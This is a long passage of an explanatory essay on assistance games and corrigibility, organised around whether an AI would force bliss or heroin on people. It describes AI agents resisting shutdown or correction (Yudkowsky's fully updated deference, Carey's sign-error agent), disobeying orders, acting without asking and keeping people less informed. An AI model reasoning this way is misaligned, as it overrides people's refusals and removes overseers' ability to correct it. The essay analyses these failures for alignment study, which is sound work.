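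### Stated views, laws, literature and regret

People's explanations, laws, novels and regrets are also evidence of what they care about, and they make the argument stronger. But as with a refusal of heroin, each is evidence that people care about more than pleasure only if it would be less likely in people who cared about pleasure alone.

Most drug laws are weak evidence that people value anything besides pleasure. A country of people who wanted only pleasure would still have reason to ban heroin, because addiction and overdoses destroy so much of it. A ban on a harmless drug that produced lasting happiness would be much stronger evidence, but no legislature has had such a drug to ban.

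The agent can learn more from people's stated reasons than from their refusals alone. For example, someone might say she would refuse even a perfectly safe machine because she wants her friends to be real. Most of the people who chose reality in Rowland's study gave reasons that treat reality as valuable in itself, but they might not act on those reasons. One commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls people's predictions of their own behaviour "next to worthless" and thinks the streets would be deserted if an experience machine were easy to get, though that is also only a prediction. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, offers some evidence from real behaviour, pointing to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But they share that world with other real people, so their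 attachment to it does not show that they would be content with simulated company.

Fiction contains evidence on both sides. In the film *The Matrix*, the character who betrays his friends for a comfortable life in a simulation is a villain. In Clifford Simak's novel *City*, most of humanity gives up human life for a far more pleasurable existence in another form. Stories also influence one another and their audiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, may have made people more hostile to Nozick's machine. If so, an agent that counted the film and its viewers' survey answers as separate evidence would repeat the mistake made with the 100 heroin refusals.

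Regret about drugs is also ambiguous, because addicts can regret the damage to their health, money and families without objecting to the pleasure. The agent would learn more from regret about a harmless illusion. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. If he found out, he would probably regret even the years when he was happy. Someone who wanted only pleasure would regret finding out, but would have no reason to regret the happy years.

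### Wanting and liking

The calculation so far has counted only refusals. On the agent's original figures, someone accepts heroin with probability 0.10 if the hedonism hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. One acceptance therefore doubles the odds on hedonism, which cancels about 13 refusals. If 93 people refused and 7 accepted, the odds would be about 0.84, close to where they started, even if every decision were independent.

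But drug-taking is not clear evidence that people want pleasure. As with Olds's rats, wanting can increase without liking. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects studies in which the two come apart:

- Chocolate milk tastes just as good to people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of the neurons that produce dopamine.
- Drugs that block dopamine make people want amphetamine and cocaine less, but leave the pleasure of taking them intact.
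- Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food, yet show no more sign of enjoying it when they get it.
- When drugs raise people's dopamine, the increase matches how much they say they want more of the drug and does not match how much they say they like it.

A person may therefore take a drug because she craves it, whether or not pleasure is what she ultimately prefers. To the extent that craving explains her behaviour, both hypotheses predict it equally well and the agent learns little. Counting one cause many times is especially dangerous here. If the agent watched one addict take ten doses and doubled the odds on hedonism each time, it would put them at 1,024 to 1. Her first dose, before any addiction, is much better evidence than the next nine, though she may have taken it out of curiosity or because her friends did.

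The distinction also weakens the evidence from refusals. Someone who has never taken heroin has no craving for it, and her lack of interest does not show how much she would enjoy it. The agent's rationality model determines whether it should treat her refusal as a preference or as a possible mistake.

The essay's conclusion that people want more than pleasure has some support from an experiment with rats. When the rats were short of salt for the first time, they wanted intensely salty food that they had never enjoyed, so remembered pleasure cannot explain the desire. But another commenter objects that people may just want a "dopamine hit" as well as pleasure, in which case a machine would only have to stimulate wanting and liking together. The studies of dopamine do not rule this out, so an agent that relied on them could correctly reject the hypothesis that people want only pleasure and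 still think that the right kind of brain stimulation would give them everything they want.

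## When does uncertainty lead the agent to ask first?

If the evidence leaves the agent unsure whether people want bliss, it can still ask them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an uncertain machine would prefer to do so. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot does not know U, and it moves first. It has three options:

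- It can act at once without the human's approval, which gives her U.
- It can do nothing, which gives her 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. In the bliss case, the plan is to implant the electrodes, U is how much better or worse her life would be with them, and switching the robot off means refusing.

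A rational human who knows what she wants allows the plan if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so she gets max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The robot does not yet know U, so it values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average over U's possible values. If it does not wait, it can only choose the better of acting, worth E[U], and doing nothing, worth 0.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so:

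E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because the human's decision can then prevent harm that acting would cause or allow a benefit that doing nothing would lose. If the robot is certain that the plan cannot be harmful, waiting and acting are equally good.

Suppose the agent thinks bliss is worth +10 to a woman with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Implanting the electrodes without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks, she accepts in the first case and refuses in the second, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent should ask even though it thinks she probably wants bliss.

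### How often can people be wrong?

This calculation assumes that she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether bliss would be good or bad for her, asking is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

The agent expects to do better by asking first only if e, the rate at which the person is wrong, is below one third. Above that, it expects to do better by implanting the electrodes without asking.

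More generally, if a plan brings a gain g with probability p and a loss l otherwise, asking beats acting when:

e < (1 − p)l / ((1 − p)l + pg)

The numerator is the expected harm that a correct refusal would prevent. The denominator is that harm plus the expected benefit that a mistaken refusal would forgo. The larger the possible benefit, the fewer mistakes the agent can tolerate. In the earlier example, bliss was worth +1,000 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise, so the threshold is 90/190, or about 47 per cent. If the agent put the possible gain at 10,000 instead, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent.

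People may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The earlier figures for the safe pleasure machine imply an error rate of 0.2 in both directions, so asking is worth 5.6, acting is worth 4, and the agent asks. With the figures that allowed for reluctance to make any drastic change, people refuse 70 per cent of the time if they want only pleasure and 90 per cent of the time if they do not. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the agent acts without asking. The reluctance that made a past refusal weak evidence also makes it less useful to ask for a new answer.

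Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under this model, even with β at 0.1, the woman would wrongly refuse bliss worth 10 only 27 per cent of the time and wrongly accept bliss worth −20 only 12 per cent. Asking would be worth about 5.4. These figures are probably too optimistic, because nobody has experienced permanent bliss, and high stakes do not help people judge something they have never tried.

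For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that waiting improves on the best alternative by:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as its value rises. A correction occurs when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions follow her preferences closely. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, the first term is small and the second is large, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that the robot's choice depends on just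 five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less able to choose good plans to propose, and this drawback grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

### Should the agent obey people who make mistakes?

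In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They proved that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that infers what she wants from her orders and acts on that does better than one that simply obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when doing so was the best choice. The less rational the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying her.

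These results assume that the robot can represent every feature the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those features from the robot's model, it disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. An agent that cannot represent a wish for real friends might likewise treat a person's refusal of bliss as an error.

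In one tested safeguard, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether it would have chosen the same actions itself. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model of the person's preferences is missing something, so it keeps obeying. This works for repeated tasks, but an agent deciding whether to put someone in permanent bliss can't practice on that person first. The broader advice, to err on the side of obedience while such models are unreliable, would still protect that person.

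### Neth's two objections

Neth, writing in *Philosophical Studies*, accepts the proof but argues that real agents may not meet its assumptions. He first objects that an agent might not value learning. The proof resembles I. J. Good's (1967) theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. Good assumed that learning does not change the available options or how much the decision-maker values them. He also assumed that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

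An agent might break either of the last two assumptions. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that followed one might avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that dislikes acting on imprecise probabilities might also avoid evidence. Exact Bayesian updating can require more computation than any real machine can perform, and a sophisticated agent would know that its updating might fail. If it gives any nonzero probability to such a failure, maximizing expected utility requires it to turn down free information in some situations.

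But an agent that does not ask might also leave people alone. Suppose the agent has a simple form of risk aversion. It values a gamble at the worst outcome plus each successive improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Implanting the electrodes without asking is then worth −20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8, which is worse than doing nothing. If the woman errs 40 per cent of the time, asking is also worth about −0.8, so the agent neither asks nor acts. An agent that maximized expected utility would implant the electrodes here. Neth's first objection removes the guarantee that the agent will ask, but in this case the agent's risk aversion still prevents forced bliss.

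The second objection, which is more serious for bliss, is that even an agent that values learning may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain is only 0.5, so Rob does better by booking at once if the chance of a wrong answer is above about 1.2 per cent (0.5/41 in the formula above).

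Alice's answer might mislead Rob because he mishears her, because she is deceiving herself, or because she is lying, perhaps for strategic reasons. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that the human has no incentive to lie in their version of the game, in which she tells the robot some of her preferences and it tries to satisfy them. This partly answers the worry about strategic lying, but it doesn't address self-deception or mishearing. Neth also argues against designing the agent to ignore the possibility that answers are misleading, because such an agent would be bad at any task that requires an accurate understanding of people.

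An agent can learn from a person's answer without deferring to it. If Alice's answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. If Rob could hear her answer and still do as he liked, he would book the hotel whatever she said, so the answer would be worth nothing to him. A refusal can also fail to change the agent's decision about bliss. With refusal rates of 70 and 90 per cent, a refusal lowers the agent's probability that the woman wants bliss only from 80 to about 76 per cent, and implanting the electrodes still has an expected value of about 2.7. If nothing requires the agent to accept her answer, it might ask, hear "no" and go ahead, so protecting her requires giving her a veto as well as listening to her.

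A defender of assistance games could say that an agent is right not to defer when people's answers are unreliable. Neth agrees that this is rational from the agent's point of view, but points out that the decision may look terrible to everyone else if the agent has a strange prior. Assistance games were supposed to spare designers the need to write down people's preferences correctly, but writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard.

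Nobody appears to have published a reply to Neth, though an earlier post by Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, comes close to one. In a comment below it, Gleave doubts that strict deference is achievable or even desirable, and prefers an assistant that asks only when it is genuinely uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated. But Neth argues that designers have no guarantee of getting that calibration right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, instead looks for systems that would accept human correction even if parts of their code were wrong. According to MIRI's summary of this work, *New paper*, shutdown might then depend on one small verified module instead of a correct prior.

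### When the agent and the person know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an agent may have reason not to ask even if the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth:

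| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve only when she has the new system, because she can't see the code. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even though it shares her goal and she makes no mistakes.

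If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely decide alone. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the woman more information can, surprisingly, make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant of the example, this happens when she learns exactly which version of the system she has, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her one more message can also make it wait less often.

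The agent would probably know more about what the electrodes do, while the person would know more about what she cares about. If the agent could tell her everything it knew, it could leave the decision to her. It could explain the medical risks, but it might have no way to convey what a lifetime of bliss would be like. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant has asked her. Giving such a person more information can make both her and the assistant worse off, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

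### Costly and repeated questions

So far, asking has had no downside. If a question lowers the payoff by c, the agent in the main example should ask a reliable person only if c is below 4. The inconvenience of one question hardly matters when the agent would otherwise put the person in bliss for life. But Freedman and Gleave point out that questions add up, and describe a household robot that asks for approval before picking up each mug.

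If asking a question loses some value, the agent could bring about bliss through many small changes without asking. Suppose it could reach the same state in 1,000 steps, each worth a thousandth as much. Asking about one step would gain 0.004. If each question loses 0.01, an agent that considers each step separately would take all of them without asking, whereas one that considers the whole plan would ask about it once. But people judge long, complex plans less reliably than single actions. Small questions are easier to answer correctly, but asking all of them loses more value in total.

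Freedman and Gleave also show that an agent may not stop when told to. If their robot proposes a harmful action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot learns that this action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it would rather stay on and propose another. They suggest letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that "shut down" would mean that no other plan is worth proposing.

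An agent that treats every new version of an offer as a new question could keep asking until someone accepts by mistake. It might offer a pill to someone who turned down electrodes, then a simulation, then a gentler pill. Suppose she wants none of these but answers each offer wrongly 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Over 20 offers, she has about a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one, and if the bliss is permanent, she cannot undo the mistake. If the agent kept making the same offer, it should stop after two refusals, because by then it would be about 99 per cent sure that she did not want it.

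### Irreversible acts, and asking before or after

Neth argues that even rare failures to defer are worrying when an act cannot be undone. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models an assistant that cannot ask now but will learn people's true preferences later. It does best by balancing the benefits it expects in the meantime against its ability to satisfy a range of possible preferences later.

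Suppose each year of bliss is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The agent plans for ten years, counts every year equally, and will learn the truth after one. Starting irreversible bliss immediately has an expected value of 10 × 4 = 40. Waiting a year and then making the right choice has an expected value of 9 × 8 = 72, so the agent waits. If learning the truth took more than five years, the agent would do better to start the bliss immediately.

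If the bliss is reversible, the agent should impose it immediately. The first year is worth 4, and the agent can then keep or remove the bliss, for a total of 76. The desire to keep options open therefore protects people only from forced bliss that can't be reversed. Asking at the start would be worth 80, so an agent that could ask a reliable question would do that instead of imposing the trial year. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent protecting its own ability to act might stop people from correcting it.

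The total of 76 assumes that the agent can learn what the woman wants even when she is already in bliss, but bliss may change her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a human decision has no advantage if the decision does not depend on U. If everyone in bliss said yes, the agent would learn nothing by asking after the first year and would leave the electrodes on. The ten years would then be worth 40 on average, the same as if it had never asked. Asking her before turning the electrodes on is worth twice as much, because her answer still depends on what she wants.

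## Does the agent still defer once it has learned a great deal?

An uncertain agent has a reason to ask, but every answer leaves it less uncertain. In the main example so far, where bliss was worth +10 to a woman who wanted it and −20 to one who did not, the agent would ask first as long as she gave the wrong answer less than a third of the time. That limit falls steeply as the agent becomes more confident that she wants bliss:

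| Probability that she wants bliss | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking if she is never wrong | Error rate above which the agent stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Once the agent is 99% sure that she wants only pleasure, it stops asking anyone who is wrong more often than about once in 50 answers. Few people could judge permanent bliss that reliably. Just three independent observations, each four times as likely if she wants only pleasure as if she doesn't, would raise the agent's confidence from 80% to above 99%.

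The agent could still change its mind. If a refusal were four times as likely from someone who did not want bliss as from someone who did, hearing one would lower the agent's confidence that the person wanted bliss from 99 to 96 per cent, and implanting the electrodes would still have an expected value of 8.8. The agent would stop only after three independent refusals, or after 16 if it attributed most refusals to a general reluctance to change, as in the earlier figures of 70 and 90 per cent.

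The agent may stop asking even if its confidence is perfectly justified. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that each of a million people wants bliss, 99 per cent of them do, and it knows that people answer wrongly 3 per cent of the time. If it acts without asking, 10,000 people get bliss they do not want. If it asks everyone, only about 300 of those people accept by mistake, but about 29,700 of the others refuse by mistake. On the agent's scale, the missed benefits outweigh the prevented harm, so it does not ask.

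That result assumes that nobody minds being forced into something they would have chosen anyway. In this example, if being asked were worth more than about 0.1 to each person, the agent would do better to ask everyone. An agent that knew this would keep asking however much it had learned. But it would ask because people wanted to be asked rather than because it was uncertain, so the protection would depend on its having learned that people care about consent.

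Uncertainty by itself gives the agent a reason to defer only while it is still learning. If the agent correctly concludes that people do not want bliss, it will leave them alone and they will not need a veto. But if it wrongly concludes that they want only pleasure, it will have no reason to let them stop it from wireheading them.

### Learning first and acting later

The standard statement of this problem is Yudkowsky's article *Problem of fully updated deference* on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. In it, he criticizes the idea that uncertainty could make an AI corrigible, or willing to accept correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, quotes the usual definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would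 by default resist being shut down or modified.

Yudkowsky supposes that an AI considers exactly three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is correct, or at least that what they do tends to score well on it. It comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each. It has five options:

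1. Continue to pursue U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Let c be the best compromise the AI could reach under option 4, and let v₂ and v₃ be what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers shutting down to the compromise when:

0.5 × U₂(c) + 0.5 × U₃(c) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

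In a version about wireheading, U₁ could be the hypothesis that people want only pleasure, U₂ that they mainly want real relationships, and U₃ that they mainly want to run their own lives. Suppose the agent has begun to install electrodes and people are trying to switch it off. Its best compromise would score 50 out of 100 on each remaining function, while people left to themselves would reach 70 on whichever is correct. The agent should accept shutdown because people have information it lacks, even though it could do better than 70 if it knew which function to pursue.

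Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, learns as much as it can about the correct function, and then pursues what it has learned. If this option would score 95, it beats shutting down. The AI can see this option in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. It may keep asking people questions, because their answers help it learn, but it will not let them shut it down.

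The comparison may underestimate the value of shutting down. People who switched off an AI would probably repair and restart it, or use a better one, so their score might be well above 70. An agent that expected its successor to reach 96 would accept shutdown. But it would have to believe the repair would bring its goal closer to the correct one, and an agent that had become confident of the hedonism hypothesis would expect a repair to make things worse.

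Yudkowsky argues that making the agent believe it can never learn which function is correct would remove its reason to defer. The agent gains from leaving matters to people only if what they do depends on which function is correct, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If people would do much the same whichever function was correct, and the result was acceptable on all of them, the agent could probably find something that scored even better on all of them. An agent that could never reduce its uncertainty would, as Russell also says, act on the average of the functions.

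An agent that expects its way of learning to give it the right goal also has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change how it learns. Yudkowsky suggests that a truly corrigible agent would need to believe that its reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after it has allowed for that belief. He compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Yudkowsky does not claim to know how to build such an agent.

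### Does it matter if the agent's beliefs are correct?

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the agent's beliefs about people are sound, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it will know that people do not want to be killed or forced into bliss. Suppose it refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by staying on. People lose nothing if it is right, and if it is wrong, it must have started with bad assumptions or misread the evidence. On this view, the problem is the mistaken beliefs, which would be dangerous in almost any AI.

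A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that the agent can cope with irrational people as long as it knows exactly how they are irrational and gives some probability to the values they actually have. In the commenter's view, fully updated deference becomes a problem when either the agent's model of human behaviour or its prior is wrong. Someone who replied accepts that these errors are serious and says that eliminating them completely seems impossible without simulating human minds.

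This reply works well against the claim that learning is dangerous in itself, since an agent with sound assumptions generally gets better at serving people as it learns. It is less helpful to someone who wanted deference as a safeguard against unsound assumptions. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that a shutdown button is meant to be that safeguard, for use when everything else has failed, including people's attempts to give the AI the right goal.

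### Carey's agent with a sign error

Carey's main example is a small game with one mistake in the code. In a version about bliss, leaving a woman alone is worth 1. The electrodes are worth 2 to her if she would enjoy them slightly more than ordinary life, and −50 if she would hate them. The two kinds of people are equally common, and the agent does not know which she is. In 90 per cent of cases, the agent has the correct reward function. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the agent scores the electrodes at 2 if she would enjoy them and 54 if she would hate them.

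The faulty agent is uncertain about her, as an assistance agent should be, but it uses the electrodes whatever it believes about her, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. If she tells it not to, it has to treat the order as one of the occasional mistakes it expects people to make. In 5 per cent of cases, the agent is faulty and the person hates the electrodes. The result is then −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

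Carey then gives the human a shutdown button. The faulty agent ignores it for the same reason. But if the programmers hard-code the agent to stop when told to, the human can order it to leave her alone and shut it down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.9.

The protection lasts only until the agent finds a way to avoid the situation in which she can press the button. It knows that it will have to obey the button, so it has a reason to keep away from it. Carey tries two ways of removing that reason:

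- Programmers could give the agent a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts itself down even when it has the correct goal, and is useless.
- They could compensate the agent for being shut down with whatever reward it expected to lose, an approach called utility indifference. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the button costs the agent a little, and fails if it brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the agent could use the button's parts for something else.

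The off-switch results do not cover these cases because they assume that the agent reasons from the correct reward function and prior. Carey points out that more evidence will not necessarily correct the error. Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys at first while checking how well it can predict a person's orders. But if the robot treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, it will predict the orders perfectly, pass the check, and then always carry out the worse one. An agent that could not distinguish an evening with friends from a convincing simulation of one might likewise pass the check and then provide only simulations.

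These examples show that an uncertain agent can ignore correction, but not how often it would. Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50, and a sign error in a real system might show up in the first test. His broader point does not depend on those numbers. An agent cannot be uncertain about an error it cannot represent, however uncertain it is about everything else.

### Can people still correct a confident agent?

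An agent can also resist correction without any error in its code. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two block shapes. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. The robot considers both shapes possible and updates by Bayes' rule, but it assumes that she acts as if she were working alone.

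She puts a block at the side. Someone building her shape would always do this, while someone building the other would do it half the time, so her action only doubles the odds on her shape. If the robot starts by giving her shape a probability b, its new probability is:

2b / (1 + b)

When b is one third, the result is exactly one half. When b is lower, the robot still thinks she wants the other shape and completes it with its next block. Putting a block on top would not help her, because it would be evidence for the other shape. So she cannot correct the robot once it is more than two thirds confident in the wrong goal, even if it thinks she is perfectly rational.

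Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume the person is trying to tell it something. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top. Because she put the block at the side, the robot concludes she wants the shape that requires a side block. They prove that for a certain class of games, this lets a person convey any possible goal in one step, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

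An agent could interpret a refusal of bliss in the same way. If it knew that accepting was the obvious way for her to show she wanted pleasure, and that she knew it was watching for a signal, it would learn far more from her refusal than it did from her avoidance of heroin. This would make even a confident agent easier to correct. But it works only if one of the agent's hypotheses matches what she is trying to say. Carey's faulty agent has no such hypothesis, because she is better off with the electrodes under both of the hypotheses it considers.

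### What Russell and Yudkowsky said to each other

Scott Alexander tried to explain Yudkowsky's argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He then published comments on it from Yudkowsky and from Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it does not know which colour they like. It asks them, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

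This AI asks sincerely and acts on the answer, but it asks only about the part of its goal that it is still unsure about. An agent certain that people wanted only pleasure might likewise ask each person which pleasant sensations she preferred, but never ask whether she wanted the electrodes.

Russell made three objections, the first to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. He thought this was true only of deep learning systems, at most, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but said nobody knows how to make such a system care about things in the outside world, such as actual paperclips, when all it receives is a webcam image. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built three years later does not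 settle this, because its goals are arrangements of blocks in a world that a computer fully defines.

The second objection was to Alexander's remark that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to program the rules for learning them. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method and proving that it works is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong goal, the AI will pursue that goal and will not let anyone shut it down, even though it learned the goal from people.

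Russell's third objection was that the AI would allow people to switch it off. He argued that it would start with a weak prior over many utility functions and converge gradually, and that while it could still learn, it would act cautiously, observe and ask permission. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop asking once it no longer expected to find evidence worth the effort of looking, which could happen before it became certain. It would foresee that point and protect itself beforehand.

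Russell also applied the off-switch result to Yudkowsky's sixth option. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as another action the AI could propose. If the AI thinks people might object, because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should let them decide. He saw no problem if the AI was certain that watching was harmless. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* reaches a similar conclusion about its own examples, where a robot that refuses to shut down usually waits for more information and is unlikely to carry out the plan people have just rejected.

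### Which of these claims conflict?

Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that an agent with nothing left to learn will act on its best estimate. They disagree about whether it would accept shutdown before then, which depends on why it thinks people press the off switch. The off-switch proof assumes that a person stops the agent only when stopping is better by the agent's own goal, and an agent that believed this would always allow shutdown. Yudkowsky's agent expects people to sometimes press the switch even when staying on would score higher, so it regards some of their corrections as mistakes. Russell is right about the first agent and Yudkowsky about the second. Real people make mistakes, so an accurate agent would be more like the second, though it might still defer if it thought those mistakes were rare.

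Alexander thinks the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Russell said the paperclip example needs a prior that rules out everything except paperclips in one of three colours. He added that if the prior excluded people's exact utility function but included one 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. But Alexander had used the same figure to argue that an AI whose goal was 0.1 per cent wrong would still resist being switched off.

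Russell and Alexander are measuring different things. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 possible futures and gets 999 of them right, the best of which is worth 90. It scores the remaining one, permanent bliss, at 100, although people would value it at 0. The agent therefore chooses the worst future. Russell avoids this by defining the difference between the agent's goal and people's preferences as how much people lose when the agent acts on its goal. A small difference is then harmless by definition, but nothing in the exchange shows that an agent would get that close. Alexander's point about shutdown could also be true of an agent that did, since it might refuse to be switched off and still give people nearly everything they want.

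Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would lead to a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. Russell expects a broad prior to prevent this. Neither offers evidence from a working system, and Carey's examples support only the weaker claim that such failures are possible.

An agent that understood people's tastes, friendships and fears in detail could still impose bliss on them if its only mistake was about whether those things matter to them apart from the pleasure they bring. It could do this before it had learned all it could about people. With the values used here, it would stop asking once it was 99 per cent sure on that question, unless people's answers were almost never wrong.

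## What if bliss changes the behaviour the agent learns from?

The agent could reach that level of confidence from behaviour that bliss produces. A woman who had refused the electrodes would probably ask to keep them once they were in, as Olds's rats kept returning to the pedal. If the agent counts her request as evidence of what she prefers, forcing bliss on her creates evidence that she wanted it. An agent that can predict the request could count it as evidence before implanting the electrodes.

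### The heroin model

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small formal model of this worry in a forum post, *Heroin model*. An assistance-game AI makes one decision, whether to force heroin on a person. She then responds in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. Her response hardly affects her welfare, but it reveals her preferences. She will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on her, and moderately avoid it if the AI leaves her alone.

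The AI considers five simple utility functions, which range from her liking heroin a lot to her disliking it a lot. If she likes it a lot, forcing it on her scores 2 and refraining scores −2. If she dislikes it a lot, the scores swap. Mild preferences score 1 and −1 instead. The AI also considers 20 compound functions, in which her preference depends on whether the AI forced the drug on her. In one of these, she likes heroin a lot if forced to take it and mildly dislikes it if not. Forcing then scores 2, because she gets something she likes a lot, and refraining scores 1, because she avoids something she mildly dislikes.

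The AI starts with a probability of 0.45 that she dislikes heroin and 0.45 that she dislikes it a lot. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to her liking it a lot, forcing it on her would have an expected value of:

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Refraining would be worth +1.15, so the AI refrains.

Now suppose that before it decides, the AI learns that people seek more heroin after being forced to take it but avoid it when left alone. The AI assumes that people are rational. A rational person who always disliked heroin would not seek more, and one who always liked it would not avoid it, so only the compound function above fits both reactions. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every other function by zero, so the compound function's probability rises to 1, however improbable it was at the start. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on her.

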